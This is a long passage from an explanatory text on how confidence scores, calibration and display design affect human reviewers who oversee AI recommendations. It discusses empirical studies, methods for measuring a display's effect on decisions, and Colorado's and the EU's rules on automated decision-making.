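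A risk band can be less misleading than a precise number. If a claim's score could easily have been five points higher or lower, the difference between 62 and 64 means little, and calling both claims "medium risk" avoids implying that it matters. But near a cut-off, the same imprecision means that chance may decide whether a claim is green or red.

Employers can get many of these benefits without showing reviewers the colour. An insurer could use bands to send easy claims to trainees and allow more time for difficult ones, while the screen shows only the evidence in the file. Reviewers might still guess the band from the queue or the time limit. Mixing some low-risk claims into the high-risk queue would make guessing harder, but reviewers would then spend more time on claims that probably don't need it.

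## Confidence scores

The invented claims screen shows "confidence 80%" below its red label. A reviewer could use this number to decide which recommendations to check closely. This helps only if correct recommendations get higher scores than wrong ones and the reviewer can do something useful with a doubtful case.

### Risk, confidence and average accuracy

A risk score estimates how likely an event is, such as a claim turning out to be invalid, while a confidence score estimates how likely the system's output is to be correct. When a system picks the more likely of two answers, either score can be calculated from the other.

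Confidence scores are more confusing when the system recommends an action. The insurer that worries most about fraud refuses any claim with more than a 25% chance of being invalid, so its system recommends refusing a claim with a 40% chance. But the system also predicts, with 60% confidence, that this claim is valid. If the screen shows "refuse, confidence 60%", an employee will naturally think the claim is probably invalid, which is the opposite of what the system predicted. The insurer therefore has to make clear whether the score describes the prediction or the recommendation.

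Average accuracy describes a system's record over many cases. If four-fifths of claims have clean receipts and the rest have smudged ones, a system that is right 90% of the time overall might be right on 98% of the claims with clean receipts but only 58% of the claims with smudged ones. An employee can't tell from the average which kind of claim is on the screen. The average can also go out of date, as it did in the heart-sound trial.

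### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts rain with 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. The next table shows an invented claims system with the same fault.

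| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 points |
| 75% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 10 points |
| 90% | 500 | 350 | 70% | 20 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of recommendations in each row, is called the expected calibration error. Here it is 13.4 points.

Developers can often reduce this error without changing the model's predictions much. Nizri and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast rain in Australia, then adjusted its probabilities to match how often it had rained at similar scores. The calibration error fell from 8.9 points to 0.8, while accuracy stayed at about 80%.

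A calibrated score can still be useless. The system in the table is right 66% of the time overall, so it could show "66%" on every claim and be almost perfectly calibrated, but employees couldn't use the scores to decide which claims to check. The score also needs discrimination, which means that right outputs tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The scores in the table have an AUROC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

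### How far a score should move a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer has read a file and thinks the recommendation is 40% likely to be right, and the screen shows 90% confidence. If recommendations of this kind are right half the time in general, and the reviewer and the system rely on independent evidence, the reviewer can combine the two by multiplying the odds:

(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 6.

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of about 86%. But if outputs marked 90% are right only 70% of the time, the calculation should be

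(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 1.56,

which is a probability of about 61%. A reviewer with an approval threshold of 70% therefore approves after taking the score at face value, but would override after correcting it. The correction makes no difference to a reviewer with a threshold of 50%, who approves either way, or to one with a threshold of 90%, who overrides either way.

The 86% figure depends on both assumptions. If the system's recommendations are right 80% of the time, a score of 90% is only slightly better than normal. The reviewer's 40% and the system's 90% both already include that record, so the reviewer has to divide the combined odds by the usual odds of 4 to 1 to avoid counting it twice. The combined odds then fall from 6 to 1.5, and the reviewer's belief that the recommendation is right falls from 86% to 60%.

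The software's evidence may also overlap with the reviewer's. If the reviewer has already considered everything the software used, the score adds no information and the reviewer's belief should stay at 40%. Few reviewers will do these calculations, but they show how much a score should change a reviewer's belief.

### Early experiments

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 profiles, they made their own prediction and then chose between it and a model's. Half the participants saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

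When the model's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the score switched to the model more often than those who did not. Below that, the score made little difference. The pattern was the same when participants had to choose without seeing the model's prediction. Participants used the score sensibly, but it did not detectably improve the accuracy of their final answers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same profiles were hard for both people and the model. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. When the model's confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already, so there were few mistakes for the score to correct. When its confidence was low, participants were no more accurate than the model, so relying on their own judgement didn't help.

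The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by showing them marital status, which their version of the model was trained to ignore. This made no significant difference, but marital status added little information, since the model was 83% accurate on test data without it and 84% accurate with it. With only 36 people seeing scores and 36 not, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

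Another early study (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared the influence of confidence scores and a model's overall accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that stated confidence affected whether people in the study believed an answer was right, but that the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on acceptance. Nizri and colleagues summarise the study as showing that confidence had minimal impact on trust. The two summaries differ in emphasis, but in both the system's track record mattered more than its confidence scores.

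### Learning to correct misleading scores

People who see how often a system is right might learn to correct its confidence scores. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this by showing 200 participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgement was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the scores meant.

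Each participant completed 50 trials with one of four kinds of score. The AI was right half the time in every group.

| Type of score | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy | 42% | 69% |

Participants shown inflated confidence scores at first believed 62% of the AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

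These results are encouraging, but the scores were unusually easy to learn from. Based on the settings Li and Steyvers report, the AI was right only about 1% of the time at an inflated score of 60%, but about 95% of the time at 80%. Participants just had to find the score in between above which answers were usually right. Most real systems don't separate right and wrong outputs this clearly, so reviewers would need many more cases to notice a pattern.

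Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, within a single short session, whereas claims employees rarely get such feedback. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or absent.

### Overstating confidence on purpose

Designers who calibrate confidence scores assume that people take the numbers at face value. Nizri and colleagues start from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk in which people treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. If people respond to "90%" as though it meant 80%, a designer could show 90% when the real figure is 80%.

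They tested this adjustment in two experiments, one on rain and one on loans. In the rain experiment, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration alone did not make participants' decisions follow the predictions more closely. Their decisions followed the calibrated predictions significantly more closely after the adjustment, although they did not report trusting the model more.

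People who follow predictions more closely don't necessarily make better decisions. The adjusted score will also mislead anyone who takes it literally. If people can learn to correct for inflated scores, as they did in the dot experiment, the benefit may fade with experience.

Nizri and colleagues cite research by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) in which overstating an AI's confidence improved people's final accuracy. This could happen when people give good advice too little weight, as most participants in the face experiment did. But inflated scores also make wrong recommendations more persuasive. An employer that relies on inflated scores would have to keep checking that reviewers still trust the system too little.

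### Resisting and misreading scores

A high confidence score doesn't always bring people closer to the system's answer. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. A fictitious AI rated each account from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "true"), and participants answered on the same scale. Participants were told that the AI was either 54% or 89% accurate overall.

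Participants' answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's when the AI called an account a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it called an account true. The more confident the AI was that an account was a lie, the more participants' answers differed from its own.

Part of this may come from the scale. Someone who always answers 0 is 5 points away from an AI score of −5 but 45 points away from a score of −45. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same should have happened when the AI called an account true, and in those cases participants' distance from the AI's score did not vary significantly with confidence. The study also measured this distance rather than whether participants approved the AI's judgment, and a participant who moves from −45 to −10 still agrees that the account is a lie.

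Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. First, people may overrate their own ability to detect lies, and participants who thought they could outperform the AI tended to depart further from it. Second, people may normally assume that others are honest and worry about the social consequences of a false accusation. In the threshold model, this worry makes a wrong approval worse, so reviewers need stronger evidence to accept an accusation. But this worry doesn't explain why they would resist more as the AI becomes more confident.

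The researchers assigned confidence levels at random, so high-confidence verdicts were no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones. Participants therefore lost nothing by ignoring the confidence level. They erred by departing from the verdicts of the AI, which was more accurate than they were. Its AUROC for telling true accounts from lies was 0.90, compared with 0.76 for the people it advised.

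Other displays of uncertainty fail because people can't read them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed 16 nurses and ward managers forecasts of staff absences and of how much care patients would need. One version put a shaded band around each forecast line, wider on days when the forecast was less certain.

Participants could nearly always identify the days on which the schedule needed changing, scoring 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed days and wrongly chosen ones. But they scored only 0.38 and 0.31 on two questions about which days were most or least certain. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part, even when a note on the screen explained how to read it.

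The bands also made participants less confident in their decisions, with average ratings falling from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. Many participants had misunderstood the display that lowered their confidence, although lower confidence can be reasonable because forecasts of staff absences weeks ahead are uncertain. Rollwagen and colleagues did not measure whether the bands changed which recommendations people accepted.

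Some participants didn't know what to do with the information. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning for spare staff on days when the forecast of absences was uncertain.

### Doubt expressed in words

Language models can express doubt with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Poelitz and colleagues tested such hedges using recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose one of 24. The person couldn't see which piece the model had chosen. The 210 participants took that person's place, read the model's messages and indicated whether they would accept its choices. Only about 36% of the choices were right.

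The last column of the table applies the reported acceptance rates to 100 choices, 36 of them right. It counts accepting a right choice or declining a wrong one as a good decision.

| What participants saw | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | Good decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 42 |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 56 |
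| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| The same, with hedges where the model reported uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

With only the original messages, participants accepted right and wrong choices equally often. Well-placed hedges helped them almost as much as seeing the board. But the researchers used the correct answers to place those hedges, which no working system could do.

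The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were much less useful. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong choices, but about 64% of all choices were wrong, so random hedging would have worked nearly as well. When a hedge fell on a right choice, 49% of participants accepted the choice, compared with 87% of those who had seen the same description without a hedge. Overall, participants were more cautious but no better at telling right choices from wrong ones. Poelitz and colleagues cite a similar result by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy.

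The source of these hedges shows why calibration and discrimination need separate tests. Across all the recordings, GPT-4.1 was right 53% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned to its choices as it wrote them averaged 97%. When the researchers instead asked the model to state a probability for each piece, its average confidence in its choice was 55%, close to its accuracy. But the AUROC of these stated probabilities was only 0.65, and on the recordings that participants saw it was 0.5, which means they were no better than chance at distinguishing right choices from wrong ones.

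### When a calibrated score helps

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations with calibrated scores. It marks 700 as high-confidence, of which 95% are right, and 300 as low-confidence, of which 60% are right, for a total of 845 right recommendations. Reviewers accept the high-confidence recommendations and decide the low-confidence cases themselves.

| Reviewers' accuracy on the 300 low-confidence cases | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
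|---|---|
| 55% | 830 |
| 60% | 845 |
| 80% | 905 |

The scores are equally good in all three rows. They improve decisions only if the reviewers are better than the system at the cases that are hard for it. Zhang and colleagues' participants were not, but a claims employee might be, for example because they know that a particular repair shop always issues handwritten receipts.

A score can also help reviewers who are no better than the system, if they can get new evidence. Suppose a phone call to the customer always reveals whether a recommendation is right, and employees have time for 300 calls. They will find 120 of the system's 155 mistakes if they call about the 300 low-confidence claims, but only about 47 if they choose claims at random.

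The other 35 mistakes are among the high-confidence recommendations, which nobody checks. If the system starts making more mistakes there, perhaps because fraudsters have learned what it looks for, employees won't notice. Making 30 of the 300 calls about randomly chosen high-confidence claims would give the insurer some warning. At the original error rates, employees would then find about 110 mistakes instead of 120.

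## Measuring how much a display changes decisions

An insurer that adds a confidence score to its claims screen can judge the effect only by estimating how often employees would have approved the same recommendations without the score. Comparing one month's approval rate with the next isn't enough, because the claims, the staff or the software may have changed too.

### The effect to measure

The effect of a new display on a set of cases is

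approval probability with the new display − approval probability with the old display.

Nobody can observe the same decision both with and without a display, because an employee who has decided a claim with a confidence score on the screen can't decide it again as if they had never seen the score. Researchers therefore compare groups of cases or reviewers that differ, as far as possible, only in the display.

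Anyone measuring a display's effect should calculate it separately for right and wrong recommendations. In the earlier example of a pre-selected Accept button, the effect was 3 percentage points for right recommendations and 12 for wrong ones, but only 3.9 overall because nine in ten recommendations were right.

Splitting the results this way requires someone to find out which recommendations were wrong. That person should work from the file without seeing the recommendation, because it could influence a checker as easily as a reviewer. Even a good checker will make some mistakes, which distort the result. If the checker mislabels 5% of right recommendations and 5% of wrong ones, the group labeled wrong will contain 45 right recommendations and 95 wrong ones, and the measured effect on that group will fall from 12 points to about 9.

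### Better judgement or greater readiness to accept

Signal detection analysis, which Benk and Miller used to compare two designs, measures reviewers' judgement and their readiness to accept separately. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones:

*d′* = z(share of right recommendations approved) − z(share of wrong recommendations approved).

The criterion is the amount of evidence a reviewer wants before approving:

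criterion = −½ × [z(share of right approved) + z(share of wrong approved)].

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A lower criterion means reviewers approve more readily.

The table applies these formulas to the earlier example and adds an invented screen that highlights any evidence against the recommendation.

| Screen | Right approved | Wrong approved | *d′* | Criterion |
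|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 80% | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| Accept pre-selected | 98% | 92% | 0.65 | −1.73 |
| Contrary evidence highlighted | 98% | 67% | 1.61 | −1.25 |

Both new screens raise approval of right recommendations to 98%. Pre-selecting Accept does this by lowering the criterion, while highlighting the evidence doubles sensitivity (*d′*) and barely changes the criterion. The formulas assume that reviewers' impressions of right and wrong recommendations follow bell curves of equal width. If they don't, a change in reviewers' readiness to approve can alter *d′* by itself, so the fall from 0.80 to 0.65 when Accept is pre-selected may not mean that reviewers became worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

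When a display improves judgement, people accept more right advice and reject more wrong advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. ChatGPT-5 supplied an answer to each question, and six of the ten were right. People who saw only the AI's answer chose it 62.5% of the time when it was right and corrected it 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. People who also saw an explanation written by the AI chose right answers 89.2% of the time and corrected wrong ones 47.5% of the time. If the explanation had only made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, they would have corrected fewer of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. This is a firmer result than the rise in corrections, for which Cohen and colleagues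 give the same test statistic as for overall accuracy, probably a copying error.

A similar experiment with visual puzzles produced a different pattern. People who saw a written explanation agreed with right answers more often than people who saw the AI's probability for each option (84.2% against 75.8%), but corrected wrong ones less often (16.2% against 37.5%). The differences weren't statistically significant, though they would fit a greater readiness to accept the AI's answers. The two groups also reviewed different recommendations, because one AI model supplied the explained answers and another the probabilities. The researchers chose puzzles so that each model was right six times out of ten.

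In both experiments, a correction meant rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one. The correction rates therefore understate how often people rejected bad advice, because they exclude cases where someone replaced one wrong answer with another.

### Randomising by case or by reviewer

Comparisons are most reliable when the display is chosen at random. If the insurer randomises by case, each employee sees Accept pre-selected on some claims but not on others, so careful and careless employees contribute to both sets of results. This design assumes that the screen for one claim doesn't affect how the employee handles the next. An employee who gets used to pressing Enter on pre-selected claims may start to approve the others just as quickly, which would make the measured effect too small.

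If the insurer randomises by reviewer, each employee uses one screen for the whole trial. Habits can then form as they would in normal use, and a long trial can detect a gradual loss of attention. But employees with different screens may discuss them, and one group may by chance get more of the careful employees. The Bronx trial of opioid defaults randomised whole sites, and its two groups differed by ten percentage points in their share of small prescriptions before the default changed.

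### Recording an answer before the advice appears

Researchers can also ask each reviewer for an answer, show the advice and see whether the answer changes. Cohen and colleagues did this with 27 people, who each solved up to 16 visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw a text or heatmap explanation. They could change their answer each time.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
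|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made participants more accurate but did not raise their confidence. The explanation did raise it, with no gain in accuracy. Participants who were more confident at the start were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer, with the odds about 42% lower for each extra point of initial confidence.

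The method assumes that committing to an answer doesn't change how people treat the advice, but it may well. In the 2021 meal experiment, answering first was one of three designs that together reduced wrong approvals, so the measurement can shrink the effect. The method also assumes that only the advice changes between answers, but someone who looks at a hard puzzle again may solve it unaided. Cohen and colleagues could have measured that gain with a control group that answered twice without advice, but their experiment did not include one.

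On its own, the method compares having advice with having none. A researcher can compare two displays by randomising which one appears after the first answer.

### Planting known errors

Wrong recommendations can be rare, and often nobody knows which ones are wrong. Researchers can solve both problems by planting errors, as Anthropic did when it showed testers a dangerous command.

The planted errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, because an employee who spots a power cut dated 1924 may still miss one at the wrong address. They also have to be rare enough that reviewers don't change their behaviour. If an insurer replaces 100 of its 900 correct recommendations with planted errors, the share of wrong recommendations doubles from 10% to 20%, and a reviewer who notices will sensibly check more files. If an employee approves a planted refusal, the insurer must be able to cancel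 it before the customer receives it.

### Comparing cases beside a cut-off

When a display changes at a particular score, researchers can compare cases just above and just below it, as Albright did in Kentucky. For a screen that turns from green to red at 50, the comparison is valid only if nothing else changes at that score, such as whether a supervisor must sign, and nobody can move a claim across the line. If employees can re-enter details until a claim they believe in drops to 49, the claims just below the line will be better than those just above it. The result also applies only to claims near the line. The red screen might not affect decisions about a claim at 95, which would look suspicious without it.

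### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

Clerical mistakes can give judges false recommendations, which few courts would do deliberately as an experiment. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, studied such mistakes in Maryland, where judges do not have to follow the sentencing guidelines. Bushway and colleagues report that 10% of the recommended sentences, which are calculated using worksheets, were miscalculated.

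Calculation errors can show how much a recommendation influences a sentence, because they change the recommendation without changing the crime. Without such an error, a long sentence after a harsh recommendation is normally weak evidence of influence, because the seriousness of the crime could explain both. Suppose two similar defendants should each have received a recommendation of 24 months, but an error on one worksheet reduced it to 18. If the sentences in such pairs average 24 months with the correct recommendation and 21 with the wrong one, the six-month error shortened sentences by three months, or half its size.

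Bushway and colleagues found no evidence that the guidelines directly affected sentences for property crimes, perhaps because judges had so much experience with such cases. Sentences for rarer crimes with more complicated rules were more sensitive to recommendations, both accurate and inaccurate. They also found tentative signs that parole boards later counteracted the remaining influence. If so, the errors changed time served less than they changed sentences.

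*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises the study as finding that judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences, and tended to discount those that were mistakenly high. This fits Albright's idea that a lenient recommendation protects a judge from blame, but judges may also have found the inflated recommendations easier to recognise as mistakes.

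The design assumes that worksheet errors are unrelated to anything else that affects the sentence. Complicated cases probably produce more errors, so researchers have to compare cases with errors to equally complicated cases whose worksheets were correct. Someone who sympathises with a defendant may also be slower to notice a mistake in the defendant's favour, and the judge may share that sympathy.

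### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

De-Arteaga and colleagues used a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study how staff responded to wrong scores. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. From August 2016, workers saw a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, for the risk that a child would be removed from home or referred again. If any child's removal score was 18 or higher, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, but a worker could still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

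Because of the fault, some database searches wrongly returned zeros, and the screen showed scores that were too low or too high. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones on the screen.

After the county introduced the tool, the mix of cases that workers investigated changed. Among calls whose recalculated scores met the mandatory cut-off, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The overall rate does not show this change because it was about 45% both before and after.

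Workers investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They partly resisted the errors, even though doing so meant going to a supervisor. But the nine-point gap doesn't measure the label's influence, because the wrongly marked calls had lower recalculated scores, and workers who ignored the screen would probably have investigated fewer of them anyway. A better test is to compare calls with similar recalculated scores but different displays.

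The researchers came close to this by looking at the calls that should have been marked as mandatory. Workers investigated about the same share of these calls whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too low seem to have had little influence on decisions in these high-risk cases.

Workers also distinguished between calls with similar displayed scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose risk it understated and about 30% of the rest. They were less successful when the score overstated the risk. They investigated those calls clearly less often than correctly scored ones only when the displayed score was among the highest.

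This fault was probably easier to resist than many others. Workers could still open the county's records, which contained the correct child-welfare history even when the score had missed it, and they had learned to make these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped, but could not test this. People who had always used the tool might have done worse, and nobody could have found the mistake in the records if the records had been wrong too.

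The recalculated scores may also make workers look better than they were. Some differed from the originals because information about a family had changed after the call, for example when a different adult became the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation uncovered that information and raised the recalculated score, the worker who ordered the investigation would appear to have spotted an error that didn't exist at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes probably affected the scores less than the fault did.

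### How many cases a test needs

Researchers often plan experiments for 80% power and 5% significance. With 80% power, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 5% significance, a display that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect. If the approval rates with the two displays are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed for each display is about

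(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To detect a rise in overall approval from 90% to 92%, the insurer needs

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 cases per display.

To detect a rise from 80% to 85% among wrong recommendations, it needs

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 900 wrong recommendations per display.

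If one recommendation in ten is wrong, each display needs about 9,000 cases to include 900 wrong recommendations. A test with 3,200 cases per display would include only 320, and would miss the rise from 80% to 85% more often than not. Planting enough errors to make one recommendation in five wrong would reduce the number of cases needed per display to about 4,500.

These figures assume that each case provides separate evidence. That isn't true when the insurer randomises whole reviewers, because 100 decisions by one hasty employee mostly reveal that this employee is hasty. The number of cases then has to increase by a factor of

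1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of relevant cases per reviewer and *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between reviewers. The table assumes that *ρ* is 0.05 and that each reviewer decides 100 cases.

| Effect to detect | Cases per display, randomised by case | Cases per display, randomised by reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall approval, 90% to 92% | 3,200 | 19,000 (190 reviewers) |
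| Approval of wrong recommendations, 80% to 85% | 9,000 | 13,000 (130 reviewers) |

For overall approval, the factor is 5.95. For wrong recommendations it is only 1.45, because each reviewer sees just ten of them.

Giving each reviewer more cases soon adds little information. With *ρ* at 0.05, one reviewer can never provide more information than 20 independent cases (1/0.05). An office with 12 reviewers on each screen therefore has the equivalent of at most 240 independent cases per screen, even if the reviewers process thousands. It could instead randomise by case, or switch reviewers between screens every few weeks and accept that some habits will carry over.

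Small laboratory experiments have the same problem. Cohen and colleagues compared displays for visual puzzles, testing each display with 20 participants, who each saw four wrong answers. Even if the 80 responses per display had been independent, the experiment could reliably have detected only differences of about 20 points or more, which helps explain why the 21-point gap in corrections was inconclusive.

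### Colorado's presumption of influence

For legal reasons, employers in Colorado may soon need evidence of whether software influences their decisions. The state's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act covers software that "materially influences" important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets out the Act's definition of this term. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or recommending.

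The department adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that make this easier to establish. Staney (2026) quotes the main provision in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a blog post about recruitment. The state presumes material influence if the software produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

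One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

Earlier drafts applied the presumption only when the decision matched the output, a condition that National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* describes in the 6 October version. Staney's account of the adopted rule does not mention this condition, but it lists a decision that contradicts the output among the evidence an employer can use. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at the October public hearing disagreed about cases in which the software and an independent reviewer reach the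 same result.

A match between an employee's decision and the AI's recommendation is weak evidence that the recommendation influenced the decision. Suppose employees working alone would reach the recommended decision in 850 of 1,000 cases, and reach it in 900 when they can see the recommendation. If seeing the recommendation never leads anyone away from the recommended decision, it has changed 50 decisions, and the other 850 would have matched anyway. A randomised test could estimate the number of changed decisions, but it couldn't identify which applicants were affected, and the presumption applies to decisions about particular people.

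Evidence of a thorough review is also incomplete, because a reviewer can study a file carefully and still give the score too much weight, as some of Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists seem to have done. A judgement recorded before the output appears would be stronger evidence, and one of the two standards the department proposed in August listed it. Such a record could also hurt an employer, since it would show every case where a reviewer changed a decision after seeing the score.

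The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules become final 20 days after publication. A court order also prevents Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the court rules on the AI company xAI's expected motion to block it.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Once the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to design those systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency. The article gives particular emphasis to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions.

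Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggests that awareness alone may not change much. Article 14 sets no limit on wrong approvals and doesn't require an experiment. But a provider that planted errors in a trial could tell regulators how many the reviewers caught, which would be more informative than a training certificate.

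## Linking changed decisions to outcomes after deployment

A well-run test can show that a new display changed a thousand decisions. To learn whether those changes did any good, someone has to find out what happened to the people affected, which is often impossible to do for everyone.

### The harm in marginal cases

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications. With the old screen, reviewers grant 6,000 loans, and borrowers default on 240 of them (4%). The lender then pre-selects "grant" for more applicants. In a randomised test, reviewers using the new screen grant 7,000 loans per 10,000 applications.

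If the lender applies the old 4% default rate to all 7,000 loans, it will expect 280 defaults. But reviewers had already approved the applications that looked safest, so the 1,000 added loans are likely to be riskier. If 12% of them default, the total will be 360, with 240 from the original 6,000 loans and 120 from the added ones.

The lender can't tell which borrowers owe their loans to the new screen, but it can still work out how often those loans fail:

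marginal harm = change in harmful outcomes / change in grants = (360 − 240) / (7,000 − 6,000) = 12%.

The new average default rate is only 5.1% (360/7,000), which hides how risky the marginal loans are.

The other 880 added loans were repaid. If a default costs the lender ten times as much as a repaid loan earns, the new screen loses money, because 120 defaults cost as much as 1,200 repaid loans earn. Based on the old average default rate, the lender would have expected 960 repaid loans and 40 defaults, which would have made a healthy profit. The lender gains only if a default costs less than 7.3 times (880/120) what a repaid loan earns. This calculation leaves out the borrowers, who may have used a loan to buy a car or avoid eviction. The rise in missed court dates and pretrial crime in Kentucky also has to be weighed against the successful releases.

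Economists call this ratio an instrumental-variable estimate. Besides comparable groups, it needs two conditions.

The display must affect outcomes only through the reviewer's decision. Suppose the new screen also sends borrowers payment reminders, which prevent 60 of the original 240 defaults. Total defaults then fall to 300 and the ratio falls to 6%, although 12% of the added loans still default.

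The display must also not change any decisions in the opposite direction. Suppose it adds 1,500 loans and removes 500 others. If 12% of the added loans default and 4% of the removed ones would have defaulted, the number of defaults rises by 180 − 20 = 160. Dividing by the net increase of 1,000 loans gives 16%, which is higher than the default rate in either group. A confidence score could easily change decisions in both directions, because a high score encourages approval and a low one discourages it.

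### Outcomes that nobody sees

The lender can calculate its 12% only because it made the extra loans. It never learns whether the 3,000 applicants it still refuses would have repaid. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way. It makes the quality of overrides hard to judge, because the lender can't tell which refusals were mistaken.

Randomly assigning applications to strict and lenient reviewers can help estimate how some of the applications that strict reviewers refuse would have turned out. If a strict reviewer grants 600 of 1,000 applications and 24 of those loans fail, while a lenient colleague grants 700 of another 1,000 and 36 fail, the failure rate for the 100 extra loans is 12%. This assumes that the lenient reviewer would grant every application the strict one would. If the lenient reviewer is also worse at spotting bad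 risks, the estimate reflects differences in both skill and leniency. The method also can't estimate the failure rate for the 300 applicants whom even the lenient reviewer refused.

A lender could learn about applicants it would otherwise reject by lending to a random sample of them. If it lent to 200 and 40 defaulted, it would estimate the default rate among all such applicants at 20%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. It would also lose money on the 40 defaults. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random, so it would have to ask independent judges to re-examine a sample of files instead. The judges could assess whether each decision was reasonable, but they couldn't determine what a detained defendant would have done if released.

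Researchers can sometimes follow up refused cases elsewhere. An applicant may borrow from another lender, and a woman whose scan looked clear may later be diagnosed with cancer. Hoffman and colleagues followed up passed-over job applicants who started work later. But the people who can be traced may not be typical, and a refused borrower who repays a smaller loan elsewhere might have defaulted on the larger one.

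### Why the reversal rate on appeal is not the error rate

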